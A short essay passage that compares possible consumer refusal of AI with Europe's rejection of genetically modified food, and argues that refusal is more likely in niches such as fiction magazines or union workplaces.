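General use of AI meets almost none of these conditions. The biggest difference is in what people lose by refusing. Modified soya made farming cheaper, but shoppers could see no benefit from it in a biscuit, whereas a chatbot helps the person who would have to give it up. Refusal could still spread if a scandal on the scale of mad cow disease destroyed trust in AI, but people would then need a substitute that did the same work.

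Particular uses of AI meet the conditions much better. A fiction magazine has one editor, more human stories than it can print and readers who dislike AI writing, although it can't always detect AI-written submissions. A union contract puts workers in a similar position by letting them refuse as a group. Such refusals are likely to resemble Europe's, with strict rules for the product customers see and few for the work behind it. For example, a publisher may reject all AI-written novels while its staff use AI to write contracts.
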